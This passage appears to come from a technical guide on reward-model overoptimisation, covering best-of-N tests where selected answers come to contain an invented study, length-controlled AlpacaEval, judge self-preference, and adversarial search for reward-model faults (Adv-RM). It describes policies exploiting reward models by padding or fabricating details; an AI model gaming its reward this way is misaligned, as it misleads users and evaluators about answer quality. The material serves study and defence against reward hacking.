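| 64 | 4.15 | 1.03 | 96% | 2.12 | 1.76 | 12% |
| 256 | 4.20 | 1.00 | 100% | 2.40 | 1.20 | 40% |
| 1,024 | 4.20 | 1.00 | 100% | 2.87 | 0.26 | 87% |

Testing only up to N = 16 would suggest that the correction worked, since padding has disappeared and quality is much higher than before. But at N = 1,024, the corrected model selects worse answers than the uncorrected one did, because it rewards the invented study. The uncorrected model did too, but padded answers scored higher, so fewer than 2% of the answers it selected contained the study at any N.

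Developers who logged only answer length would miss the replacement, because the selected answers stay short. They would see it if they also logged how many names, numbers and citations each answer contains, and how many of those a fact-check can't confirm. Other useful features to log are formatting, words that express certainty, agreement with the user and text copied from the prompt.

Developers should log the share of answers with each feature as well as the average. At N = 64, the share of answers with an invented study has risen sixtyfold, but the average of 0.12 invented studies per answer looks negligible. To find features that nobody has listed, developers can look for phrases that become much more common between N = 1 and the largest N, and read the highest-scoring answers themselves.

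### Length-controlled win rates and the choice of judge

Human judgement is the best measure of quality, but most researchers use a language model. AlpacaEval, a common test, compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, and GPT-4 Turbo picks the better one. This judge favours longer answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), a regression estimates how often the judge would prefer the model if both answers had the same length:

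$$P(\text{model wins}) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi \tanh\!\Big(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

Here $m$ is the model and $b$ the baseline, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of their answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of the length difference, and $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$. After fitting the weights to the judge's choices, one sets the length term to zero and averages the resulting probabilities. For example, if $\phi = 1$ and one of two equally good answers is longer by one standard deviation, the judge picks the longer one 68% of the time. Without the length term, the estimate is 50%.

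When Dubois and colleagues told one GPT-4 model to be either concise or detailed, its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its length-controlled win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Controlling for length also raised the win rate's rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models.

The regression can separate length from quality only if the length difference varies between instructions. If a policy pads every answer by the same amount, the regression may put some of the judge's length bonus in the model term and count it as quality. The correction can also take credit away from answers that are longer because they contain needed detail. Developers should report both the raw and length-controlled win rates, especially since most of the length-controlled gain in Kim and colleagues' results was credit for shorter answers.

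Length control leaves the judge's other biases in place. In the constructed example, suppose the judge also rates answers with invented details 2 units too high. It then gives the answer with the invented study the same rating as a correct answer, and its average rating stays at 2.0 from N = 16 to N = 1,024 while true quality falls from 1.94 to 0.26. Adjusting for length changes nothing because the answers with invented details are short.

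A judge is more likely to share the reward model's faults if it also produced the training data. Wu and colleagues found that their paraphrase-trained reward model won up to 59% of best-of-64 comparisons with an ordinary one, but Llama-3-70B had both written the training paraphrases and judged the results. Using several judges from different developers helps. In a small comparison by Dubois and colleagues, Mistral Large gave its own answers a win rate of 45.5%, while GPT-4 gave them 32.7% and Claude 3 Opus 28.2%. All three judges still ranked the five models in the same order, but a bias of that size could easily hide the difference between two versions of one policy.

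### Adversarial training of reward models

Best-of-N finds a fault in the reward model only if the policy happens to write an answer that triggers it. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) search for faults deliberately. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a separate policy to write answers that the target reward model scores above average but a second reward model scores very low. Strong disagreement between the two models suggests that the answer lies outside their training data.

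Disagreement is a useful signal only when it is large. Its correlation with a gold model's score was close to zero (−0.05) for ordinary answers and −0.70 for answers from the search. Adv-RM therefore keeps only answers that cause much more disagreement than the starting model's answers usually do.

Bukharin and colleagues tested three highly ranked reward models. The table shows how often each judge agreed that the answer found by the search was worse than another answer the reward model had scored lower.

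| Reward model | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Each reward model had a different weakness. For the 70-billion-parameter one, an evaluation that relied on Llama 405B would have missed most of the failures that people saw. (The human figures come from four annotators and about 50 pairs per method.)

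To repair the reward model, they paired each answer from the search with a good ordinary answer and labelled the ordinary one as better. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the original preference data, trained a new reward model from scratch and repeated the search on it. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the resulting policy worse, perhaps because the pairs were too similar.

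A policy trained on the repaired model kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as one trained on an ordinary reward model. It also trained more stably than a policy that used RRM's shuffled pairs, and the two methods can be combined. Accuracy on RewardBench barely changed (83.3% before, 84.0% after), so a test on fixed pairs would not have shown nearly all of the benefit. In the experiments with a gold model, the policy's best score improved only slightly, and the main gain was that quality did not collapse later. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours, three times as many as ordinary training.

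Unlike counterfactual pairs, Adv-RM needs no list of features, so it could find a fault like the invented study. But it finds only faults that its search reaches and on which the two reward models disagree. If both models learned a length weight of 0.8 from the same biased labels, padding raises both scores by 2.4, so they don't disagree. Counterfactual pairs are better suited to finding this shared bias because they test padding directly.

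Adv-RM's pairs also don't isolate a single feature, because the losing answer may differ from the winner in many ways and the label penalises all of them. When the search stops finding adversarial answers, a stronger search might still find some.

### Minimum evidence for a successful correction

Before calling a correction successful, developers should have at least the following evidence:

1. On newly edited answers, the reward model prefers the version with the corrected feature about as often as people do. Removing needed content still lowers the score.
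2. On RM-Bench, the gap between Easy and Hard accuracy has narrowed and Normal accuracy has not fallen. Accuracy on altered pairs, as in reWordBench, has not fallen either.
3. The corrected model does better than a control that received the same amount of extra training on ordinary pairs.
4. Judged quality holds up in best-of-N with N in the thousands, and in policy training that continues for at least twice the planned number of steps. More than one training run gives this result.
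5. People who don't know which policy wrote which answer prefer the new policy to one trained on the uncorrected reward. With 400 comparisons, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points. If a language model does most of the judging, it had no part in making the training data, and people have checked a sample of its decisions.
6. No other logged feature becomes much more common as optimisation increases, unless people agree that it makes the answers better.
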